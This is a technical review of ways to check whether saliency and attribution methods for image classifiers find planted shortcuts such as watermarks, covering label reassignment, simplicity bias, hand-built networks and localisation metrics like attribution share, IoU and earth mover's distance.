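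The score is more demanding than accuracy on the cue alone, because the cue has to override the hand's appearance. But it registers only changes of class, so a tag that makes pre-puberty much more likely without making it the top choice doesn't affect the score. The score also doesn't measure the effect of removing a tag from an image that has one. The thresholds are somewhat loose, since a "normal" model may still switch class in almost a tenth of cases. Pasting on an unrelated tag would be a useful control, because the model might switch to pre-puberty whenever an image contains something unfamiliar.

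The third kind of check is to break the correlation at test time. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, choose a set of features $S$, replace their values with those from a random other example, and measure the accuracy again:

$$\text{randomised accuracy}=P\big[f(\tilde x_S,\,x_{\bar S})=y\big],$$

where $\tilde x_S$ comes from the other example and $x_{\bar S}$ is the rest of the original input. With two balanced classes, about half the inputs get a cue from the wrong class. A model that depends only on the cue falls to 50%, and one that ignores it loses nothing. If a model falls from 100% to 70%, and all its errors are on the conflicting inputs, it followed the cue on 60% of them.

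This shows which feature determines the prediction when the two conflict, but not whether the other feature contributes when they agree. If the bird-and-dog network always followed the background, scrambling the backgrounds would reduce its accuracy to 50%, the same as for a network that had never learned anything about animals. Shah and colleagues therefore also scramble everything except the cue, and compare the model's raw scores as well as its accuracy. If the animal contributes at all, scrambling the animals should change the scores, even if the predicted classes stay the same.

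### Which cue a network prefers

Using these checks, Shah and colleagues found that networks can very strongly prefer the simpler of two cues. They measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary. One of their synthetic datasets has 50 features, each sufficient to determine the label. One feature separates the classes with a single threshold, while each of the other 49 needs four because the classes alternate in five bands. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their scores to chance, while scrambling the other 49 left them essentially unchanged.

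They found the same with images made by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used a ten-class version and paired digits with photographs at random in the test set. The network's predictions matched the digit's class about 99% of the time.

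Networks can prefer a simple feature even when it is less predictive than complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks removed this preference.

This is encouraging for anyone who plants a crisp watermark on photographs that are hard to classify, but they still need to check that the model relies on it. The bird-and-dog model could use both cues, so models don't always rely on only one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work had demonstrated the bias on semi-synthetic datasets, where it is relatively easy to say what a "feature" is. On natural photographs, it's much harder to say which cue is simpler.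 Zhou and colleagues warn that a cue that looks obvious to a person may not be easy for a network, citing evidence that image networks tend to rely on texture. Shah and colleagues describe experiments by Hermann and others with colour, shape and texture, in which training increased reliance on features that were already partly decodable from the untrained network. So it may be possible to guess which cue a network will rely on by examining it before training.

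### Setting the network by hand

All of these checks infer what a trained network does from its outputs. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can never guarantee that a network uses all the designed features and only those, since many equally accurate models can use different information. The paper gives the example of a network trained on two images, one per class, each with an object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the edge objects, but it was at chance when shown only the central ones. One training image per class is an extreme case, but label reassignment would not have solved the problem, because both objects were part of the planted cue.

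Their alternative is to write the network's weights themselves. In the main task, an image has patches of several target colours on a uniform dark background, and the network has to say which colour covers the most pixels. Its first building block tests whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

If $x$ is greater than $i$, the two inner terms differ by exactly 1, and otherwise both are zero. Combining two of these tests gives a detector for a single number, $I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x))$. Three such detectors, for a pixel's red, green and blue values, give a colour detector:

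$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R+I_G+I_B-2).$$

This equals 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and the network turns the counts into probabilities. Each pixel of the target colour supports the answer equally, each pixel of a competing colour weighs against it, and the background has no effect. The correct attribution therefore includes the sign of each pixel's contribution as well as its location.

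Zhang and colleagues scored the maps by F1, which is high only if most of the attribution falls on the relevant pixels and most of the relevant pixels receive it. They set the passing threshold at 0.5. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the signs of the attributions but failed when they scored positive or negative contributions separately. LIME failed with one algorithm for dividing the image into patches but passed with another, even at a stricter threshold of 0.6. Grad-CAM passed on positive contributions after Zhang and colleagues smoothed the ground truth to allow for its coarse maps.

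Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, which is slightly lighter than black. The pass somewhat overstates how well the method works, because using the true background as the baseline automatically gives every background pixel a score of zero. The baseline therefore already encodes which pixels are irrelevant, and a developer working with real photographs doesn't have that information.

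Researchers can also use a hand-set network to check the deletion tests and other proxies that people use when there is no ground truth. Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond unpredictably to colours outside the design, to imitate how a trained network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of their scores and measures the change in output. Adding the channels reduced this ranking's correlation with the ground-truth ranking from 0.42 to 0.02. For a deletion test, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

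Setting the network by hand provides this certainty but makes the network less realistic. One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small trained network, but its detectors switch off completely when a colour value is off by one. Few trained networks are likely to be so abrupt, and gradient methods may be especially sensitive to the difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully resemble a trained network and that they did not test transformers. They defend the test as a search for counterexamples, since one failure is enough to refute the claim that a method works for every model in some class. Someone who wants to use the method only on trained networks can reply that the hand-set network isn't in the relevant class.

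### A checklist

Experimenters who can change the labels should start with label reassignment at $r=0.5$, because its result needs the least interpretation. If the original labels have to stay, they need several of the other checks to make a reasonable case that the model relies on the planted signal.

| Check | Evidence of reliance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reassign labels and test on held-out data | Accuracy too far above the cap to be luck | Which parts of the cue the model uses; nearby pixels that help it read the cue |
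| Show the cue alone | High accuracy | Other features that are also enough for a prediction |
| Show everything except the cue | Accuracy at chance | Other features that the model does use, if the altered inputs confuse it |
| Run an ordinary model on the synthetic test set | Accuracy at chance, while the shortcut model is near 100% | Inserted words that the shortcut model ignores |
| Add the cue to inputs from other classes | Most predictions switch to the cue's class | Use of the cue's absence; effects too small to change the class |
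| Scramble the cue, then everything else | Chance accuracy in the first case, unchanged scores in the second | Odd behaviour on combinations that never occurred in training |
| Set the weights by hand | Known from the construction | Differences between the hand-set network and trained ones |

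## Scoring a saliency map against a known region

Suppose the X-ray developers have trained a network that certainly relies on their planted timestamp. They know which region should get high scores, and they need a number for how closely a saliency map matches that region. Researchers use several such measures, and the same map can do well on one and poorly on another.

In a 10 × 10 pixel image, the planted mark is the top row, so the target is 10 of the 100 pixels. A saliency map gives each target pixel a score of 3 and every other pixel 0.5. This map gets a perfect score on some measures, but only 40% on another, which calculates the share of the total score that falls on the target.

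### The measures

Let $s_i$ be the score of pixel $i$, $G$ the set of target pixels, $k$ the number of pixels in $G$, and $N$ the number of pixels in the image.

The pointing game, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, uses only the pixel with the highest score. If that pixel is in the target, the map is a hit, and the result for a set of images is

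$$\text{pointing accuracy}=\frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits}+\#\text{misses}}.$$

The toy map counts as a hit, and it would still count as one if the other 99 pixels were noise no higher than 3. *CAMERAS* (2021) suggests that the crude maps of the time influenced this lenient design.

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced an energy-based version, which divides the sum of the scores inside the target's bounding box by the sum over the whole image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) does the same with a ground-truth mask and calls the result relevance mass accuracy. With absolute scores, this is the attribution share:

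$$\text{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|s_i|}.$$

In the toy map, the target contains 30/75 of the total score, or 40%. In a flat map it would contain $k/N$, or 10%. Dividing 40% by 10% gives 4, which is also the ratio of the mean score in the target (3) to the mean over the image (0.75).

Other measures use only the order of the scores. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that lie in the target. Precision at $k$ is the same calculation for any $k$ the experimenter chooses. Average precision and mean rank use every target pixel's position $r_i$ in the ranking, with $P(r)$ the fraction of the top $r$ pixels that are in the target:

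$$\text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|\text{top-}k\cap G|}{k},\qquad \text{AP}=\frac1k\sum_{i\in G}P(r_i),\qquad \text{mean rank}=\frac1k\sum_{i\in G}r_i.$$

The toy map scores perfectly on all of these measures. If one target pixel dropped to last place, rank accuracy would fall to 90% and average precision to 0.91, but the mean rank would rise from 5.5 to 14.5. Mean rank is therefore much more sensitive to a single badly ranked target pixel.

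Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold $\tau$. With $A_\tau$ the set of pixels that score at least $\tau$ after scaling,

$$\text{IoU}(\tau)=\frac{|A_\tau\cap G|}{|A_\tau\cup G|}.$$

Scaling the toy map's highest score to 1 makes its background 0.17. A threshold of 0.5 then gives an IoU of 1, while a threshold of 0.1 keeps the whole image and gives an IoU of 0.1.

The earth mover's distance treats the map and the target as two piles of earth with the same total weight. It is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) converts it to a score by dividing by the longest distance in the image, $\delta_{\max}$:

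$$\text{OT}=\min_{f\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}\,d_{ij},\qquad \text{EMD score}=1-\frac{\text{OT}}{\delta_{\max}}.$$

In the toy map, 60% of the weight has to move up by an average of 5 pixels, which gives $0.6 \times 5 = 3$. The longest distance is $9\sqrt2\approx12.7$, so the score is $1 - 3/12.7 \approx 0.76$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) leaves out the "1 −", so a lower score is better in that paper.

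Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares the map with the target mask $g$, an image of ones and zeros, by their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{sg}$:

$$\text{SSIM}(s,g)=\frac{(2\mu_s\mu_g+c_1)(2\sigma_{sg}+c_2)}{(\mu_s^2+\mu_g^2+c_1)(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_g^2+c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. The table uses the whole toy image as one window, with the map scaled to a maximum of 1 and the constants omitted.

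| Measure | Toy map | Random map, roughly | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | 10% hits | Is the highest score on the mark? |
| Attribution share | 40% | 10% | How much of the total score is on the mark? |
| Rank accuracy | 100% | 10% | Are the top $k$ pixels the mark's pixels? |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.14 | Do the mark's pixels rank above the others? |
| Mean rank | 5.5 | 50.5 | How far down the ranking are the mark's pixels? |
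| IoU at half the maximum | 1 | 0.09 | Does the bright area have the mark's outline? |
| EMD score | 0.76 | 0.65 | How far is the score from where it should be? |
| SSIM | 0.68 | 0 | Does the map look like a picture of the mark? |

Developers who look only at the brightest spots can rely on the rank measures. But having 60% of the score outside the mark is a serious fault if they read the whole map to see what matters.

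The measures also differ in how they treat omissions, which need not be errors if the network uses only part of the mark. *EXACT* (2024) therefore favours measures that penalise scores outside the target more than gaps inside it. It uses precision and the earth mover's distance, though it notes that neither ignores gaps completely. On a long, thin target, the earth mover's distance can rate a map that highlights only part of the target no better than a flat map. If all of the toy map's weight were on the leftmost pixel of the mark, it would have to move an average of 4.5 pixels along the row to match the mark. The weight of a flat map would have to move the same average distance. Attribution share works better here because it gives the one-pixel map 100% and the flat map 10%.

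### Signs, scaling and colour

If five of the ten target pixels in the toy map score −3 instead of 3, the attribution share stays at 40% with absolute scores but falls to 25% with only positive scores and to zero with signed scores. The signed share can also exceed 100% when negative scores elsewhere shrink the denominator.

If the timestamp marks cancer and the map explains the cancer score, a negative score on the timestamp wrongly marks it as evidence against cancer, and taking absolute values would hide this error. Absolute values are safer for a method whose signs have no clear meaning, such as the plain gradient, where the sign only shows whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a measure that scores supporting evidence and counter-evidence separately and balances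 the two. Colour images raise the same problem earlier, when the experimenter combines three channel scores into one. For a pixel with scores of 2, −2 and 0, the average is 0 and the maximum absolute value is 2. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) mention both options in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*.

Rescaling can change the score even more. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then computes the energy-based pointing game. This would raise the toy map's share from 40% to 100%, because the uniform background scores would become 0. Published attribution shares are therefore comparable only if the maps were scaled the same way.

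### Thresholds

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how the threshold affects scores on photographs of skin lesions. The experiment applied seven attribution methods to a network trained to recognise melanoma, and compared the maps for 500 test images with outlines of the lesions at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. LIME ranked fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7. Its IoU was 0.157 at both thresholds, while the other methods' scores fell as the threshold rose.

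Integrated gradients came last at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, though Aksoy also claims that the threshold can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points". That figure comes from comparing the method's IoU at each threshold with its average performance, not from a change of rank. It is so large because the IoU at 0.7 is only 0.02.

The proposed remedy is the area under the IoU curve,

$$\text{AUC-IoU}=\int_{0.05}^{0.95}\text{IoU}(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

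By this measure, XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, came first with 0.184 and LIME second with 0.141. The threshold range is 0.9 long, so a perfect map gets 0.9 and LIME's constant 0.157 becomes 0.141. With the area, the experimenter doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the result still depends on how a method spreads its scores between 0 and 1. Squaring every score would change the area without changing the order of the pixels. Average precision avoids this problem.

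The low scores may also be partly due to the network using the skin around the lesion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) classifies comparison with human annotations as a test of plausibility. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that misses in a pointing game may be the most informative cases, because they can show that a classifier uses something unexpected.

### Target size and map resolution

A random map's attribution share equals the fraction of the image that the target covers. A share of 40% is four times chance when the target covers 10% of the image, but half of chance when it covers 80%.

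In Aksoy's results, Grad-CAM's AUC-IoU rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, which Aksoy presents as a 269% improvement. But the small lesions covered at most 7% of the image and the large ones at least 14%. A map that marked every pixel would score at most about 0.06 on the small lesions and at least 0.13 on the large ones. Three of the seven methods scored below 0.13 on the large lesions.

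Looser scoring rules also raise the chance level. The pointing game in *There and Back Again* (2020) counts a peak within 15 pixels of the target as a hit. For a 10 × 10 mark in a 224-pixel image, this margin makes the hit area about 14 times larger.

By contrast, even an ideal coarse map may score poorly. If a mark the size of one Grad-CAM cell falls where four cells meet, and all four light up equally, only a quarter of the attribution lands on the mark. To find the best possible score, the experimenter can shrink the target mask to the map's resolution, enlarge it in the same way as the map, and score the result.

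Enlarging a map can also misalign it with the image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) found that their code stretched each map over the whole photograph, although the network had received only a central square. Correcting this raised their main method's average precision from 0.398 to 0.489 and its pointing accuracy from 0.364 to 0.530.

### Maps that ignore the model

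Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method can look good by favouring the centre. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pointing at the centre of each image is surprisingly accurate. The earth mover's distance adds to this bias because the centre is closer, on average, to the rest of the image. If the toy mark were in the fifth row instead of the top one, a flat map would score 0.80, better than the informative map's 0.76 for the top row. In research on where people look in pictures, *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) found that a centred blob scored better on this distance than a real model of attention.

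Kuturin and colleagues tested how large such biases can be. They built a detector of AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews and asked whether a heatmap could justify its classifications. Their test set included 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region. They compared 15 attribution methods with three controls that do not use the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and an edge filter.

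| Map | Pointing accuracy | Average precision | Share of positive score in the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.168 |
| Centre blob | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.216 |
| Edge filter | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.252 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.287 |
| Their region-based method | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.226 |

The edge filter scored highest in the pointing game among maps available for every photograph. (The RISE method scored 0.800, but only five of its 200 maps had any positive scores.) The centre blob was level with the best method in average precision, but its success depended on the size of the edit. The region-based method beat it by 0.336 to 0.290 on small edits but lost by 0.743 to 0.925 on the eight largest, which were almost certain to include the centre.

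The results were different in a deletion test, where Kuturin and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the detector's output fell. Twelve of the 15 methods did better than random noise, but the centre blob and the edge filter did not. Occlusion, which blurs one patch at a time and records the effect, was among the best. It may have had an advantage because the test also used blurring. On an earlier detector, replacing the blur with a constant colour changed whether the region-based methods did better than noise.

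These results are more informative about the localisation measures than about the methods. The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs, so in most cases there was no detection to explain. The masks were also imprecise because they marked the area the tool was asked to edit, and in the median image 17.5% of the altered area was outside it.

Planted-signal tests need the same controls even when the model certainly relies on the cue, because each control rules out a different explanation for a good score:

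- A random map gives the chance level for the particular mask, measure and scaling.
- An edge filter shows how much of the score crisp outlines can account for. On planted watermarks it can rival real attribution methods.
- The raw image, used as its own saliency map, shows the effect of brightness. If a white mark covers a tenth of an image whose other pixels have a quarter of its brightness, the raw image has an attribution share of 31%. Gradient times input multiplies by pixel values, so it could get a similar score from brightness alone.
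- A fixed map shows the effect of position. If the timestamp is always in the top-left corner, a map that always highlights that corner is perfect. Moving the mark from image to image removes this advantage.

The controls should go through the same scaling and enlargement as the other maps. Kuturin and colleagues count a localisation method as working only if the confidence interval for its average advantage over the best control, image by image, is above zero. They group near-duplicate photographs when calculating most of these intervals, because their full set of 368 edits came from only 217 scenes.

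### Testing measures that need no ground truth

The proxies that developers use on ordinary photographs, such as deletion tests, can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies pairs of criteria that rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six methods changed with the value used to fill in deleted pixels. Developers can use planted data to check which proxies are reliable.

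In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles, either filled or in outline, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes shared the same backgrounds, so only the shape could indicate the label. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks that had reached about 99% accuracy, and measured the true quality of each map by its cosine similarity to the shape's mask. They then calculated how well each proxy correlated with this quality.

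Average Drop, a widely used proxy, had the lowest correlation. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses, so a map of all ones leaves the image intact and gets the best possible score. An existing composite called ADCC is meant to prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus Average Drop, one minus the map's average value, and the map's similarity to a new map computed on the masked image. But a map of 0.5 almost everywhere can still do well, because the network may lose little confidence on the half-bright image and the map's average value is only about 0.5. If the other two quantities were 1, the composite would be about $3/(1+2+1)=0.75$. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this trivial map got scores comparable to those of real methods.

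ROAD was much more reliable. It removes the most important pixels from one copy of the image and the least important from another, fills the gaps by blending in the surroundings, and compares the network's confidence in the two. A map with no useful order scores close to zero. Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the composite and called the result ARCC, which had the highest correlation on their shapes. On FunnyBirds, a rendered dataset that scores explanations by the parts of a bird, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. ARCC also responds to the size of the pixel scores. Raising the scores in one map to the power of 1/8, which brightens the background but keeps the order, left ROAD at 0.71 and lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63.

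That sensitivity probably helped ARCC in this comparison, because a bright background also lowers cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is also higher when a map fills the whole shape, although a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. The network may also use the background inside an outlined circle to distinguish it from a filled one. A test against attribution share or rank accuracy might therefore rank the proxies differently.

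The clearest result is that Average Drop fails, since a trivial map can score well on it with any dataset. ARCC's lead over ROAD is less certain to hold on other images. Gevaert and colleagues compared proxies on eight datasets and found that results on one did not necessarily hold on another. They recommend computing the proxies again for each use.

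## Watermarks and other artifacts added to photographs

Zhou and colleagues wanted to imitate a network that does suspiciously well on a hard task because an artifact reveals the label. To find a hard task, they trained a network on a standard set of bird photographs and picked the four pairs of species it confused most, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and used 1,000 of each for training.

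In the main experiment, published in 2021, they trained 100 ResNet-34 models, a standard 34-layer image network, from random weights. Each model was trained to distinguish one pair of species, with one of five artifacts added to some of the images. They reassigned the labels at $r=0.5$ and added the artifact only to images whose new label was positive, so only the artifact predicted the label.

| Artifact | What it changes | Strengths in the visibility experiment |
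|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Brightness | A central circle, dimmed most in the middle | Up to 0.1 to 0.3 darker, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Hue | A vertical stripe, with colours shifted one way and then the other | Shifts of 0.05 to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Noise | Random pixels in a vertical stripe | 2% to 10% of the stripe's pixels |
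| Watermark | "IMG" and four digits, somewhere in a rectangle | Font sizes of 7 to 15 pixels |

The methods tested were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients taken between the image and a set of comparison images. In the 70 networks with an accuracy above 95%, almost all of the score should have fallen on the region that the artifact could change, but no method achieved this consistently. Gradient SHAP did best. It placed an average of 69% of its attribution on regions covering 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the region received on average about 3.3 times the score of one outside. Its success depended strongly on the artifact, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

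Three further experiments tested whether the share changes when it should:

- **Accuracy.** As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the artifact, so the share should rise too. It did so most consistently for SHAP on watermarks. For other combinations, the trend was slight or noisy.
- **Visibility.** If the network uses a faint artifact, a faithful map should highlight it as much as an obvious one. Again only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend, and its share rose with the font size. This is unfortunate because developers most need help with the artifacts they can't easily see.
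- **Original features.** Zhou and colleagues trained another 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, and all of them passed 95% accuracy. The artifact's share should then be at least $1.5-r$. On watermarks, SHAP's share clearly fell as $r$ rose, and the gradient followed the predicted range only on images that had the mark. With other artifacts, even SHAP didn't show this trend. Using species that look very different, which gives the network a better alternative to the artifact, made no clear difference.

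The last experiment is the weakest evidence against the methods, because a method could estimate Shapley values for a network's output correctly and still fall outside the range. The bound of $1.5-r$ is based on dividing the network's accuracy between two groups of pixels, whereas a saliency map divides the network's output on one image among thousands of pixels.

### How much of the score should fall on the artifact

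Requiring a share near 100% may also be too strict. Attribution share adds up absolute scores, so it includes contributions that cancel each other out. Suppose the region covers 40% of the image and each pixel in it contributes 3.3, while half the pixels outside contribute 1 and half contribute −1. The outside pixels have no net effect on the output, but the region's share is only 69%, the same as SHAP's average.

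For some artifacts, the network also has good reason to look outside the region, as when it compares a dimmed centre with its surroundings. Let $C$ be the average brightness of the centre and $O$ that of the surroundings, scaled to have a variance of 1, with a correlation of $\rho$ across ordinary photographs. Dimming lowers $C$ and leaves $O$ alone, so the best linear detector has weights

$$\begin{pmatrix}w_C\\w_O\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\\rho&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}-1\\\rho\end{pmatrix},$$

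and the centre's share of the absolute weight is $1/(1+\rho)$. If $\rho=0.8$, the correct share is 56%, and a map that put everything on the centre would misrepresent the detector. A real network has more to go on, because the dimming is strongest in the middle and leaves a pattern inside the circle. The correct share for a real network is therefore unknown. The same applies to the hue stripe, whose colours stand out partly against those on either side.

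Expecting attribution to fall inside the altered region is fairer for noise and watermarks, because a random pixel or a white letter stands out from its immediate neighbours, which are nearly all inside the region. Only Grad-CAM can reasonably be excused from this, because its maps for ResNet-34 have just 7 × 7 cells.

SHAP's result on watermarks is the best in these experiments, but watermarks are also the most conspicuous of the five artifacts, and a method might highlight them for that reason rather than because the network uses them. Zhou and colleagues proposed testing for this by adding a white border to randomly chosen images. The border is then unrelated to the label, so its share of the attribution should fall towards zero as the network improves. However, they ran this kind of test only on text.

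### A watermark that carries no information

Clark and colleagues ran such a test on photographs in February 2026 to re-examine a famous result, in which LRP maps of a network that recognised horses highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) still lists this network among the popular examples of a shortcut. The tag was more common on horse pictures, and many readers concluded that LRP can reveal what a network has learned. Clark and colleagues asked whether the map would have looked different if the tag had been equally common on every kind of picture.

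The dataset has 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels square, in three versions. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark, a pale, translucent logo with lettering. In the balanced version, half of each have it, and in the third version none do. The pictures were divided into training, validation and test sets in five ways, and five small convolutional networks were trained on each version of each split. The experiment then compared the attribution maps for every test picture with and without the watermark.

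The relative importance of the watermark (RIW) is the watermark's share of the total attribution divided by the fraction of the picture it covers. A flat map, which gives every pixel the same score, has an RIW of 1. The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means it gets 24% of the total attribution.

The five methods were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backprop that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU. One version of LRP uses the ε-rule. The other, the αβ-rule, weights positive and negative contributions separately. For comparison, Clark and colleagues also scored an edge filter and the raw picture. These are the average RIW values for cats with a watermark in a fixed position:

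| Map | Trained on confounded data | Trained on balanced data | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw picture | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

On the same cats without the watermark, all of these values were between 0.97 and 1.24. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained from 45% (deconvolution) to 67% (LRP with the ε-rule) of the variance in RIW. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. This difference in training data changed the score in the expected direction for every method, and far too consistently to be chance, but most of the score on the watermark would have been there even with balanced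 training data. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

The watermark got the highest attribution scores in networks trained without watermarks. These networks ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 90% of the time on clean test pictures (an AUROC of 0.90), but only 85% of the time when half of the pictures had a watermark in a varying position. The watermark evidently affected their output even though they couldn't have learned it as a shortcut, so the high scores aren't necessarily a fault in the attribution methods.

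Clark and colleagues then trained new networks on the same pictures with the colour values reversed, so that 0 stood for the lightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The networks learned the task equally well and were still misled when the watermark stopped indicating dogs. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, adding the watermark now lowered the scores in its area, including in the confounded networks. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Only deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the watermark extra weight.

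The third experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with each pixel described by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each and brightened another quarter. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more weight in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, behaved as a good method should. It gave lightness slightly more weight in both bright and dark pictures when the network had trained on confounded data, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise.

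### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods depend mainly on salience, meaning brightness and contrast in the test image, and only slightly on what the network has learned. A defender of the methods could reply that the confounded networks gained little from the watermark, since their AUROC on confounded test data was 0.92, barely above the 0.90 that networks reached on pictures without watermarks. The maps for confounded and balanced networks may therefore have been similar because the networks were similar.

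The other test sets suggest that partial reliance doesn't explain the result. When the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs, the confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79. In the confounded data, a watermark multiplies the odds of a dog by four. If the animal alone allows an AUROC of 0.90, and this evidence is normally distributed and independent of the watermark, the AUROC of a network that combined the two perfectly would fall from about 0.95 to 0.84. The real networks therefore relied on the watermark at least as heavily as this ideal network would. In the lightness experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64, and four of the five methods still failed.

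The 2% to 3% figure makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because Clark and colleagues calculated it over marked and clean pictures together, and the difference between those accounts for most of the variance. If someone scored one watermarked cat picture with a confounded network and one with a balanced network, the confounded network would give the higher RIW about 70% of the time with integrated gradients and 75% with the αβ-rule, compared with 50% by chance. These estimates use the reported means and standard errors and assume roughly normal scores. The scores are averages over five networks, so a developer with a single network would do worse.

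A more serious limit is that several of the methods are sensitive to brightness because they multiply by the pixel's value, or behave much as if they did. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, and Clark and colleagues kept the default baseline of zero. They also gave Gradient SHAP a zero baseline, which probably explains why its scores are so close to those of integrated gradients. The ε-rule behaves much like gradient times input in networks of this kind. A pale watermark has high values under the normal encoding and low values under the reversed one, so the results of all three methods can be expected to change direction with the encoding. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, and it was the only method that did well on lightness. Avoiding the multiplication fixes only part of the problem, though, because deconvolution still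 highlighted the watermark in every network.

A baseline can sometimes be chosen without ground truth, although Clark and colleagues defend the defaults because a developer with a real network has no ground truth for tuning a method. Zhou and colleagues gave Gradient SHAP the whole test set as comparison images. The share of attribution that SHAP placed on watermarks rose with font size, which could easily be an effect of salience. But the share also rose as networks became more accurate and fell as the original features became more useful. Salience doesn't easily explain these two results, because the watermarks looked the same throughout. SHAP with a realistic set of comparison images may therefore respond to a network's reliance on watermarks much better than SHAP with a zero baseline.

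RIW also takes absolute values, which discards the sign of each score. In the confounded data, the watermark is evidence for a dog, so a signed map for the dog class should give it positive scores. In a balanced network, the scores on the watermark's pixels might be mixed in sign and largely cancel. RIW would treat these maps as equal. A signed measure could separate the networks better, at least for methods whose signs are meaningful.

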